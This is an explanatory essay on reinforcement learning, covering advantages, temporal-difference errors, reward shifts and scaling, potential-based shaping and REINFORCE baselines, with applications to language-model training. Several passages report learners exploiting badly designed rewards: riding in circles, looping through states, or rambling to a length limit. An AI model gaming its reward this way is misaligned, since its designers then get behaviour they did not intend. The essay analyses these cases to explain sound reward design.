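# Baselines, Advantages and Reward Normalization: Do Artificial Learners Run on Reward Differences?

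## Rewards, values and learning signals, and why their zero point matters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns by trial and error. The learner acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step or once at the end of a run. It adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Engineers use the method to train game players, robot controllers and language models.

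Rewards can be positive, zero or negative. Before using a reward to change the learner, many algorithms often subtract a reference level, such as the total the learner expected, and may also divide by a measure of spread. The learner then changes in response to a difference, which does not fit very well with the natural reading of a positive reward as a treat and a negative one as a punishment.

If a learner uses only differences between rewards, its designer might never need to assign a reward below zero. Some people hope the same holds for feelings. The philosopher David Pearce, for example, has proposed that sentient beings could live entirely above hedonic zero, the point where experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and still be guided by the difference between good and better. This hope rests partly on the technical premise that only differences matter to learning algorithms.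 That premise can mean several things, and an algorithm may satisfy one meaning but not another.

### A robot at a gate

A hypothetical fruit-picking robot starts every run at a gate. It can go left to a poor orchard or right to a rich one, and the run ends when it picks fruit. Going left gives a reward of 2 on the way and 4 for picking fruit. Going right gives 1 on the way and 10 for picking fruit. All of these rewards are positive.

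A *state* is the situation the learner is in, here at the gate, in the poor orchard or in the rich one. An *action* is something it can do there. A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Suppose the robot's current policy at the gate is to choose between the orchards by a fair coin toss, and in either orchard it can only pick fruit.

The *return* is the sum of later rewards, usually with a discount:

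$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the left path has a return of 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, and the right path has 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. The right path has the higher return even though its first reward is smaller.

The *value* of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The value of an action, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. At the gate, going left has value 4 and going right has value 6, so the gate has value 5 for a robot that chooses by tossing a coin. The poor orchard has value 4, and the rich one has value 10.

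The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the value of the state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Left has an advantage of 4 − 5 = −1, and right has 6 − 5 = +1. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits the advantage function to Baird in 1993 and explains that if an action's advantage is above zero, raising its probability in that state would improve the policy. The average advantage in a state, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, is always zero. So unless all the actions a policy uses are equally good, some of them have negative advantages, no matter how high the rewards are.

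Last comes the *temporal-difference error*, which compares a prediction with a slightly better-informed one made a step later:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

When the robot goes left, the error is 2 + 0.5 × 4 − 5 = −1. When it then picks the fruit, the run ends, so the value of what follows is 0. The robot predicted the reward of 4, so the error is 4 + 0 − 4 = 0.

The −1 matches the advantage of going left because, as *Subjective functions* (2025) points out, an action's advantage is the expected temporal-difference error after taking it, assuming the predictions are correct. Nothing in the robot's world is random, so the error equals the advantage on every trip. If the path to the right gave a reward of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, single trips would give errors of 0 and +2, which average to the advantage of +1. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*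 explains that a learner can therefore estimate advantages with one network that predicts state values, without a second network for action values.

### Reward, value and learning signal

Three kinds of number have now appeared, and they are easy to mix up.

The reward comes from the designer. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the common situation in which a designer, who may observe more than the learner does, supplies rewards that reflect the designer's preferences about how things should go. The designer has some freedom in choosing the numbers. To train a controller that balances a pole on a cart, the designer can give a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up, or 0 until it falls and then −1. In both versions, provided the second uses discounting, the learner maximizes its return by keeping the pole up as long as possible.

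Value is the learner's prediction. It is stored in a table or a neural network, starts at an arbitrary number and changes with experience. The gate has a value of 5, although no reward in the robot's world is 5. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists confusing reward with value first among practical pitfalls.

The *learning signal* is the number that finally multiplies a change to the learner's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior and predictions. *Generalized Advantage Estimation for Distributional Policy Gradients* (2025) gives a formula in which its role is easy to see. The formula covers policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly to raise the expected return $J$:

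$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \psi_k \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k|s_k)\right]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k|s_k)$ gives the direction to move the parameters so that the action just taken becomes more probable. The factor $\psi_k$ is the learning signal, which sets how far to move, and a negative $\psi_k$ reverses the direction. The algorithm's designer can use the return, the action value or the advantage as $\psi_k$.

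The choice between the return and the advantage can change the direction of a single update. Suppose the robot keeps one adjustable preference for each path and turns the preferences into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the gap between them. Let the step size, a small number that scales every update, be 0.1. After one trip to the left, an algorithm that uses the return raises the preference for left by 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.2, while one that uses the advantage lowers it by 0.05. (The 0.5 is the probability of the path not taken, which enters through the gradient of the softmax.) Both algorithms received the same rewards on the trip, 2 and 4. The algorithm that uses the return still learns, because a trip to the right raises the preference for right by more than a trip to the left raises the preference for left.

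A positive reward can therefore produce a negative learning signal. At the gate, the step to the left gives the larger immediate reward, 2, but its temporal-difference error is −1. The step to the right gives a reward of 1, and its error is +1. A negative reward can also produce a positive signal. If a learner expects a reward of −5 on the last step of a run and receives −3, the error is +2.

The signal also depends on how much the learner has learned. If all the robot's predictions start at zero, its first step to the left gives an error of 2 + 0 − 0 = +2. Once the predictions are accurate, the same step with the same reward gives −1.

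The reference level matters just as much. *Truncating Temporal Differences*, a paper from 1995, describes an older algorithm, advantage updating, that compares each action with the best one available instead of with the policy's average:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$$

Here $Q^*$ is the value of an action when the learner behaves optimally afterward. On this definition the path to the right scores 0, the path to the left scores −2, and no action can score above 0. The left and right paths have now scored 4 and 6, −1 and +1, and −2 and 0, with a gap of 2 each time.

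### Three senses of "relative"

People who say that a learner runs on relative reward may mean that a *reward shift*, adding the same constant to every reward, does not change the learning signal. If we subtract 10 from every reward in the robot's world, the left path gives −8 and then −6, and the right path gives −9 and then 0. Because both paths take two steps, both returns fall by 15, to −11 and −9. The value of the gate also falls by 15, to −10, so the advantages are still −1 and +1.

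They may instead mean that *reward scaling*, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, makes no difference. The advantage is not relative in this sense. With every reward ten times as large, the returns are 40 and 60, the gate is worth 50, and the advantages are −10 and +10. The same path is still better, but each update is ten times as large unless someone reduces the step size. An algorithm can cancel the factor by dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the returns, which is 1 with the original rewards and 10 with the scaled ones.

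Or they may mean that the signal measures reward *against an expectation*, as the temporal-difference error does. Such a signal is unaffected by a shift in rewards only once the expectation has adjusted. Suppose the robot's predictions have settled and the designer then subtracts 10 from every reward. On the next trip to the left, the error at the first step is −8 + 0.5 × 4 − 5 = −11, and on the next trip to the right it is −9 + 0.5 × 10 − 5 = −9. The errors return to −1 and +1 once the robot has learned the new values. A quantity can also be unaffected by a shift without involving an expectation. For example, the difference between two observed returns, 6 − 4, stays the same whenever the two runs are equally long.

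### Level, size and sign

Algorithms that "normalize" reward may remove its level, its size or some of both. Removing its sign is a different operation. The rewards −2, 2 and 6 show the differences.

| Operation | −2, 2, 6 becomes | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean (2) | −4, 0, 4 | Whether rewards were high or low overall |
| Divide by the largest magnitude (6) | −0.33, 0.33, 1 | The overall scale |
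| Keep only the sign | −1, 1, 1 | The difference between 2 and 6 |
| Take the absolute value | 2, 2, 6 | The difference between −2 and 2 |
| Add 2 | 0, 4, 8 | Where zero was |

Subtracting the mean removes the overall level but keeps every gap. It can also create negative numbers where there were none. For example, the robot's returns of 4 and 6 become −1 and +1. Dividing by a positive number shrinks or stretches the gaps but leaves every sign unchanged. Keeping only the sign removes size more drastically than dividing does, and it makes the position of zero matter more. If 3 is first added to each of the three rewards, they all become +1, leaving no differences to learn from.

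Only the absolute value discards the sign, and the result is useless for learning because a loss of 2 becomes identical to a gain of 2. Adding 2 is a shift, like subtracting the mean. It leaves no negative rewards, but an algorithm that then subtracts the mean gets −4, 0 and 4 again. A list of rewards with no negative entries is therefore poor evidence that the learning signal will have none.

Many dopamine neurons in the brain fire in short bursts that behave much like temporal-difference errors. The bursts occur when a reward is unexpected and fade once an earlier cue predicts it, and firing drops when an expected reward fails to arrive. A firing rate cannot be negative, so neuroscientists who draw this comparison treat the neuron's background rate as the zero point and read a dip below it as a negative error.

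Whether the designer can put the zero of reward anywhere is a separate question from what happens to reward inside the learner. Bowling and colleagues have an exact result on this question, from their work on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing expected cumulative reward. They start with preferences over whole histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If the preferences satisfy the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice, a utility function represents them, and its zero and unit can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

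Rewards for single steps require a further axiom, which says that putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the difference in utility between them by the discount for that step. Under that axiom the reward function is unique up to a positive scale factor, so its zero point is fixed even though its unit is arbitrary. The empty history, in which nothing happens, has utility zero, and each step adds its own reward to the discounted utility of whatever follows. A single step with reward zero is therefore as good as no step at all, while a positive reward makes it better than nothing and a negative one makes it worse. If every reward were lowered by 10, a robot that could stay switched off for a return of zero would do best to stay off.

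## What happens when a constant is added to every reward

When the robot's designer subtracted 10 from every reward, going right was still the robot's best choice, because both paths took two steps. If the right path had taken three steps, its total reward would have dropped by a further 10 (less after discounting), and the left path might have become better. A reward shift adds to or subtracts from the learner's reward at every step, so its effect depends on whether the learner's actions can change the number of steps.

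### Tasks that never end

In a continuing task with a discount factor below 1, adding $c$ to every reward changes the return as follows:

$$G_t' = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k (r_{t+k+1} + c) = G_t + c\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = G_t + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises every value by $c/(1-\gamma)$, regardless of the state, action or policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 10$, the rise is 10/0.1 = 100, so two actions worth 7 and 5 become worth 107 and 105. Their ranking and advantages stay the same.

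A blog post, *Optimal value function of shifted rewards*, proves the same result for optimal behavior from the Bellman optimality equation, which ties the value of an action to the value of the best action one step later:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Suppose every value in the Bellman optimality equation rises by the same amount $k$. The largest option stays the largest, so the maximum also rises by $k$. The left side gains $k$ and the right side gains $c + \gamma k$. The two sides still match if $k = c + \gamma k$, which gives $k = c/(1-\gamma)$ again. Once the predictions have adjusted, the temporal-difference error is also unchanged, because the shift adds $c + \gamma k - k = 0$ to it.

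*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A learner goes around a loop of three states, A, B and C, and receives a reward of 3 for the step from A to B and 0 for the other two steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of the states are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96. Adding 10 to every reward raises them to 111.07, 108.97 and 109.96. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same shift would add 1,000 to each value, but the values would still differ by only about 1 or 2. The shift doesn't change the best policy, but a learner that has to estimate such values may find that policy much more slowly, so Naik and colleagues subtract a running average of the rewards from each reward.

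### Episodes of fixed length

Now suppose that exactly $n$ steps remain, whatever the learner does. The shift adds a finite sum:

$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

Without discounting, the sum is $cn$. At the robot's gate, $n = 2$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $c = -10$, so the discounted sum is $-15$, which is the drop found earlier.

In a task with a fixed number of steps, adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the values of different states by different amounts. With $c = 10$ and no discounting, a state five steps from the end gains 50 and a state one step from the end gains 10. This doesn't change which actions are best, because the learner chooses among actions available at the same moment, and all of them have the same number of steps to come. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) state in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*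 that a constant shift preserves the set of optimal policies if, from each state, all possible trajectories have the same length. Continuing tasks and tasks with a fixed number of steps both meet this condition.

### When the learner can affect the ending

Many tasks do not meet this condition. For example, a robot that has to leave a building might receive −1 per step until it is out. Without discounting, a 3-step route to the exit returns −3 and a 10-step route returns −10, so the shorter route is better. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, each step gives +1, and the longer route becomes better because it returns 10 instead of 3. Never leaving, if the robot can do that, is better still because the return grows without limit.

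The ranking flips only if the shift $c$ is greater than 1. The long route has seven more steps than the short one, so the shift adds $7c$ more to its total, and this must exceed its original deficit of 7. If $c$ is exactly 1, every reward is zero and the robot has no reason to prefer any route.

Discounting does not solve the problem. The table gives the returns with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Behavior | −1 per step, 0 after the exit | +1 per step, 0 after the exit | +1 per step, +2 per step after the exit |
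|---|---|---|---|
| Leave in 3 steps | −2.71 | 2.71 | 17.29 |
| Leave in 10 steps | −6.51 | 6.51 | 13.49 |
| Never leave | −10 | 10 | 10 |

The last column shows what went wrong. Textbooks often treat the end of an episode as an *absorbing state*, which the learner can never leave and where it receives a reward of 0 forever. Adding 2 to every reward, including these zeros, would raise all three returns by 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, as the theorem requires, and the short route would still have the highest return. In practice the program stops when the episode ends, so the designer adds the constant only to the rewards within the episode.

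The pole-balancing controller from the previous section shows how to shift rewards correctly. One designer gives +1 for every step the pole stays up and 0 after it falls. Subtracting 1 from every reward, including those after the fall, gives 0 while the pole stands and −1 per step forever afterward. With discount factor $\gamma$, those penalties are worth the same as a single penalty of $-1/(1-\gamma)$ at the moment of the fall. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$, which doesn't change how policies rank, gives the other designer's scheme, a single −1 for falling.

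*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a more dramatic version of this effect for idealized agents related to AIXI, a mathematical model of a general learner that no computer could run exactly. Such an agent's model of the world gives each possible next observation a probability, and these probabilities may add up to less than 1. The paper interprets the shortfall as the probability of death, after which no observations arrive. Expected reward is summed only over observations that do arrive, so death counts as zero reward even though nobody assigned it that value.

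Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some available action is worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative, the agent chooses certain death whenever it can. Shifting the range of rewards to between −1 and 0 is enough to change the first behavior into the second. They caution that agents people can build may behave differently. But as at the building's exit, an agent that can stop always compares its future rewards with zero, the fixed point that Bowling and colleagues found.

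### A single reward at the end

Language-model training usually avoids the problem even though responses vary in length. Each response is an episode, which the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In many setups, the model receives a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks set $\gamma = 1$, so the return equals the final reward however long the response is. Adding $c$ to that reward raises every return by $c$, so rewards of 1 and 0, 0.5 and −0.5, or 11 and 10 all favor the same policy.

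This works only if the designer adds the constant once per response. Adding it at every token would make the total reward depend on the response's length. Responses cut off by a length limit need the constant too. Suppose correct answers receive 1, while wrong answers and cut-off responses receive 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from the rewards for correct and wrong answers but forgets the cut-off responses, rambling until the limit scores 0, the same as a correct answer.

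With $\gamma$ below 1, the shift matters again. The return from the first token of a $T$-token response is $\gamma^{T-1}$ times the final reward. With $\gamma = 0.999$, this factor is about 0.91 for 100 tokens and 0.37 for 1,000.

| Reward for correct, wrong | Short, correct | Long, correct | Short, wrong | Long, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 1.81 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
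| 0, −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.91 | −0.37 |

With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, any correct answer beats any wrong one, and a short correct answer beats a long one. With 2 and 1, a short wrong answer beats a long correct one, so a model that needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem would do better to guess quickly. With 0 and −1, the length of a correct answer makes no difference, but a long wrong answer beats a short one.

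In practice, discounting can shorten a model's responses even when wrong answers score zero. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares models trained with and without discounting on mathematics problems. On average, the discounted models wrote shorter responses and were as accurate as the undiscounted ones. For each model and dataset, the comparison uses the discount that gave the shortest responses without lowering accuracy in training, so the results reflect a well-chosen discount. In a separate test on grade-school mathematics, smaller values of $\gamma$ reliably shortened responses but sometimes reduced accuracy.

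*ProCredit* (2026) finds a similar penalty for agents that work over many turns, and calls it a length tax. An extra turn that changes nothing still delays every later reward by one turn, which multiplies it by another $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.70 on the first turn of an 8-turn solution and 0.46 on the first turn of a 16-turn solution. Models trained with discounting used fewer turns and lost accuracy mainly on medium and hard tasks, where one would expect extra turns to be most useful.

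Even with $\gamma = 1$, the learning algorithm can bring in something like a discount of its own. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, analyze proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. PPO estimates the advantage at each token by adding up later temporal-difference errors, and it multiplies an error $l$ steps ahead by $\lambda^l$. With the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 steps before the end receives less than 1% of the final error. If the other errors are small, the average signal per token in a response of $T$ tokens is roughly

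$$\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where $R$ is the final reward minus the last prediction. For $R = -0.5$, this gives −0.1 for 100 tokens and −0.01 for 1,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors longer responses when the final reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. If so, a shift that leaves the best policy alone could still push response length up or down during training.

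The evidence for this is suggestive. Fatemi and colleagues trained a small model on four olympiad problems that it always failed, with a constant reward of −0.5, and the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) fell as the responses grew longer. But the formula gives longer responses a lower loss whatever made them longer, so the correlation alone cannot show that the loss caused the growth. The derivation also assumes that $R$ has the same sign as the reward, but once the value network has learned to predict −0.5, $R$ is close to zero and so is its effect on length.

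### Survival bonuses and step penalties

Engineers often use the level of reward on purpose. A *survival bonus* is a positive reward for every step, which suits a walking robot whose episode ends when it falls over. A *step penalty* is a negative reward for every step, which suits a robot that must reach a goal quickly. Knox and colleagues point out that if a penalty of −1 in such a goal-reaching task is changed to any positive number, every optimal policy avoids the goal.

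Adding even a small constant to every reward could change the best behavior in their own delivery task. A vehicle moves on a grid and receives +50 at its destination, −50 if it hits a sheep and −1 for each step on ordinary road. Some cells also contain a coin worth +1, which stays in place after the vehicle collects it. A step onto a coin therefore gives at most 1 − 1 = 0, and the vehicle gains nothing by driving back and forth between two coins. If the designers added 0.1 to every reward, 502 steps onto coins would earn more than the delivery.

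A step penalty that is too large causes the opposite failure. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a language model has a 20% chance of finding it if it writes another 1,000 tokens. At 0.001 per token, the penalty for those tokens is 1, while the expected gain is only 0.2. The model gets the most expected reward by stopping at once, even though a wrong answer is useless to the person who asked.

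*DeepRLHacks*, an attendee's notes on an August 2017 talk by the reinforcement learning researcher John Schulman, advises scaling rewards but not shifting them, because a shift "affects agent's will to live". The phrase is a joke about episode length, and the notes explain that a shift changes how long the designer wants the agent to survive. The advice is sound for tasks that the agent can end, but in a continuing task, a shift does not change which policy is best.

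In imitation learning, researchers built in survival bonuses and step penalties without meaning to. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined algorithms that learn from an expert's demonstrations using a *discriminator*, a network that estimates the probability $D$ that a given step came from the expert. One common reward formula, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, and another, $\log D$, is never positive. Both rise with $D$, so both seem to encourage the learner to act like the expert, but they have opposite effects on the length of an episode.

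Kostrikov and colleagues show this with an expert that goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. An imitator instead goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A perfectly trained discriminator gives the step back a reward of about zero, since the expert never takes it. With the positive formula and base-10 logarithms, the step from 1 to 2 earns 0.30 and the step to the goal earns 0.48. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's path has a return of 0.77, while the detour has a return of 1.06 because it collects the reward for the step from 1 to 2 twice. The imitator therefore gets a higher return by looping, even though the discriminator correctly identifies the bad step.

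They also tested the positive formula with an untrained discriminator fixed at $D = 0.5$, which carried no information and gave every step the same positive reward. A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, trained on this reward, reached about a third of the expert's score, more than a robot trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A constant reward is zero reward everywhere plus a constant, so all of Hopper's skill came from the shift. Its episodes ended when it fell, so it could collect more reward only by staying upright longer.

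The same formula failed on tasks that required speed. With 600 demonstrations, a simulated robot arm did not learn to reach a block as quickly as possible. The negative formula has the opposite weakness, since it penalizes every step and a learner can reduce its total penalty by ending the episode early. A third formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can give positive or negative rewards. But early in training the discriminator easily recognizes the unskilled learner, so most of the rewards are negative and learners often end episodes early with this formula too.

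Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by applying the discriminator to the absorbing state as well. They marked the state with an extra input and learned its reward from the demonstrations instead of leaving it at zero. The arm then quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrators.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often want to add rewards that guide a learner toward a distant goal, but these can create loops much like the imitator's. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, describes a learner that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for progress toward the goal, and it learned to ride in circles because it gained reward while approaching the goal and lost none while moving away.

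Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that rules this out. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds to the reward for each step

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, moving from 3 meters away to 2 would earn +1 and moving back would earn -1, so the rewards for riding in a full circle would add up to zero.

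With discounting, the proof adds up the extra rewards over $n$ steps. Each potential along the way appears twice with opposite signs, and only the two ends are left:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In a task that never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. Every return from a state $s$ then changes by $-\Phi(s)$, whatever the learner does. The new action values are $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, so the ranking of actions in each state stays the same.

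*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change to the rewards, except a positive linear transformation, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. Added rewards derived from a potential can differ from state to state, so they are far more useful as guidance than a constant. A constant shift in a continuing task is the special case in which every state has the potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$, since $F$ then equals $c$ on every step.

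If episodes end, the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ does not vanish. It depends on the state in which the episode ends and can change the best policy, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains. Suppose two exits give rewards of 5 and 4, and the designer has assigned them potentials of 0 and 3. Without discounting, the better exit gets a total of 5 and the worse one gets 7. Marek Grześ proposed setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode, and *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that this works even when episodes vary in length.

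The same repair makes a constant shift safe. In the building example, with $c = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, every state inside has a potential of −20 and the end state has a potential of 0. The shaping reward is 2 on ordinary steps and 0 − (−20) = 20 on the step through the door. This single reward of 20 replaces the endless twos in the last column of the earlier table and gives the same returns.

With Grześ's repair, if the only real reward is at the goal, all episodes that start in the same state and miss the goal have the same return, however close the learner came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions* therefore gives up the guarantee for part of its method to speed up learning.

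Potential-based shaping can speed up learning without changing the best policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potentials added to its initial action values. In a continuing task, adding $c$ to every reward is therefore like lowering all of the learner's initial action values by $c/(1-\gamma)$.

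## Baselines and advantages in policy-gradient learning

Adding a constant to every reward can leave the best policy unchanged but make it much harder to find. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy using a random sample of actions and rewards, and the added constant makes the updates noisier without changing their average. Subtracting a *baseline*, a reference level that does not depend on the action taken, can remove most of this noise.

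### The REINFORCE update

Consider a learner that makes a single choice and then receives a reward $R(a)$ for the action $a$. Its expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)$$

The learner cannot work out the gradient of this sum directly, because it sees only the reward of the action it took. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the sum into an average over the learner's own choices:

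$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\right]$$

The learner can therefore try one action, multiply its reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and treat the result as an estimate of the true gradient. The estimate is unbiased, which means that its errors average out to zero. With a step size $\alpha$, the update is

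$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 and named it REINFORCE.

In a task with several steps, the probability of a whole run is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms have zero gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. Each action then contributes $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ times the return. The learner can leave out rewards from before the action, since the action could not have affected them.

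### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

Suppose the learner uses $R - b$ in place of $R$. The baseline adds the following amount to the expected update, apart from a minus sign:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\right] = b\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Action probabilities always add up to 1, so no parameter change can raise all of them at once. Adding a positive constant to every reward pushes up the probability of whichever action is sampled, but these pushes cancel on average across actions.

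The proof takes $b$ out of the sum, which is valid only if $b$ does not depend on the learner's action. If a designer used the reward just received as the baseline, every signal would be $R - R = 0$ and the learner would never change. The baseline can still differ from state to state, because the proof applies to each state separately.

### A learner with two actions

The smallest example has two actions and one parameter. The learner takes the better action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the sigmoid of $\theta$. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ for the better action and $-p$ for the worse one. At $p = 0.5$ these are +0.5 and −0.5.

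With rewards of 1 and 0, the learner's update (before multiplying by the step size) is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 if it takes the better action and 0 × (−0.5) = 0 if it takes the worse one. Adding 100 to both rewards changes the updates to 101 × 0.5 = 50.5 and 100 × (−0.5) = −50.

| Rewards | Baseline | Update after better action | Update after worse action | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
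| 101, 100 | None | 50.5 | −50 | 0.25 | About 2,525 |
| 101, 100 | 100.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The mean update is 0.25 in every row, as the proof requires. But with rewards of 101 and 100, the learner would have to average about 40,000 updates to match the precision of one update with rewards of 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean reward, 100.5, removes the variance entirely. The better action then has a signal of +0.5 and the worse one −0.5, and because the gradients also have opposite signs, both updates are exactly 0.25.

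The noise can seriously disrupt learning. With a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, a learner that tries the worse action first moves $\theta$ from 0 to −5, and its chance of taking the better action next time falls from 50% to 0.7%. It will then usually need many more tries to get the experience that would correct the mistake.

### The baseline with the least variance

The mean reward happened to be the perfect baseline in this example, but usually it is not. Write $z$ for the gradient of the log-probability, treating it as a single number for simplicity. The variance of the update is

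$$\mathrm{Var}\left[(R-b)z\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)^2 z^2\right] - \left(\mathbb{E}[Rz]\right)^2$$

The last term does not involve $b$. Setting the derivative of the other term to zero gives $-2\,\mathbb{E}[Rz^2] + 2b\,\mathbb{E}[z^2] = 0$, so the variance is smallest at

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R z^2]}{\mathbb{E}[z^2]}$$

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives the version for many parameters, which replaces $z^2$ with the squared length of the gradient. The formula is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to actions with large gradients, which tend to be the unlikely ones. It equals the mean reward if reward and squared gradient are uncorrelated, for example when all the gradients are the same size, as they are at $p = 0.5$.

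Now suppose the learner has improved and takes the better action 90% of the time, with rewards of 1 for the better action and 0 for the worse one. The mean reward is 0.9. The gradients are 0.1 for the better action and −0.9 for the worse one, so the worse action has 81 times the weight of the better one in the formula for $b^*$. The best baseline is $1-p = 0.1$.

| Baseline at $p = 0.9$ | Update after better action | Update after worse action | Mean | Variance |
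|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (mean reward) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.0576 |
| 0 (none) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 (least variance) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

Here the mean reward is a worse baseline than none at all, with 64 times the variance. This contradicts an informal proof sketch on an internet forum, according to which moving rewards away from an average of zero must always raise the variance. Adding $k$ to every reward changes the variance by

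$$2k\,\mathbb{E}[Rz^2] + k^2\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]$$

The cross term can be negative even if the rewards average zero, contrary to the sketch's assumption that both terms are non-negative. For example, rewards of 0.1 and −0.9 average zero when the first has probability $p = 0.9$. Adding 0.9 to both makes the cross term −0.1296 and the squared term +0.0729, so the variance falls from 0.0576 to 0.0009. For large shifts, the squared term is larger in magnitude than the cross term, so the sketch's conclusion that rewards far from zero slow learning still holds.

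Most algorithms use an estimate of the mean because it is much easier to learn than $b^*$. Variance is also not the only way a baseline affects learning. Chung and colleagues found that two baselines with the same variance can lead to very different learning, since positive and negative signals have different effects. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) studies natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales updates according to how strongly they change the policy. Its variance has no upper limit with or without a baseline, but subtracting the value, with suitable step sizes, guarantees that the learner finds the best policy. The paper attributes this to the baseline making the updates less aggressive.

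### From reward comparison to learned values

Reference levels were used before REINFORCE. In his 1984 doctoral thesis, Richard Sutton studied *reinforcement comparison*, in which the learner predicts its reward from experience and changes according to the difference between the actual and predicted reward. Williams included a baseline in the REINFORCE formula, and the "OR" in the name stands for "offset reinforcement", the reward minus the baseline.

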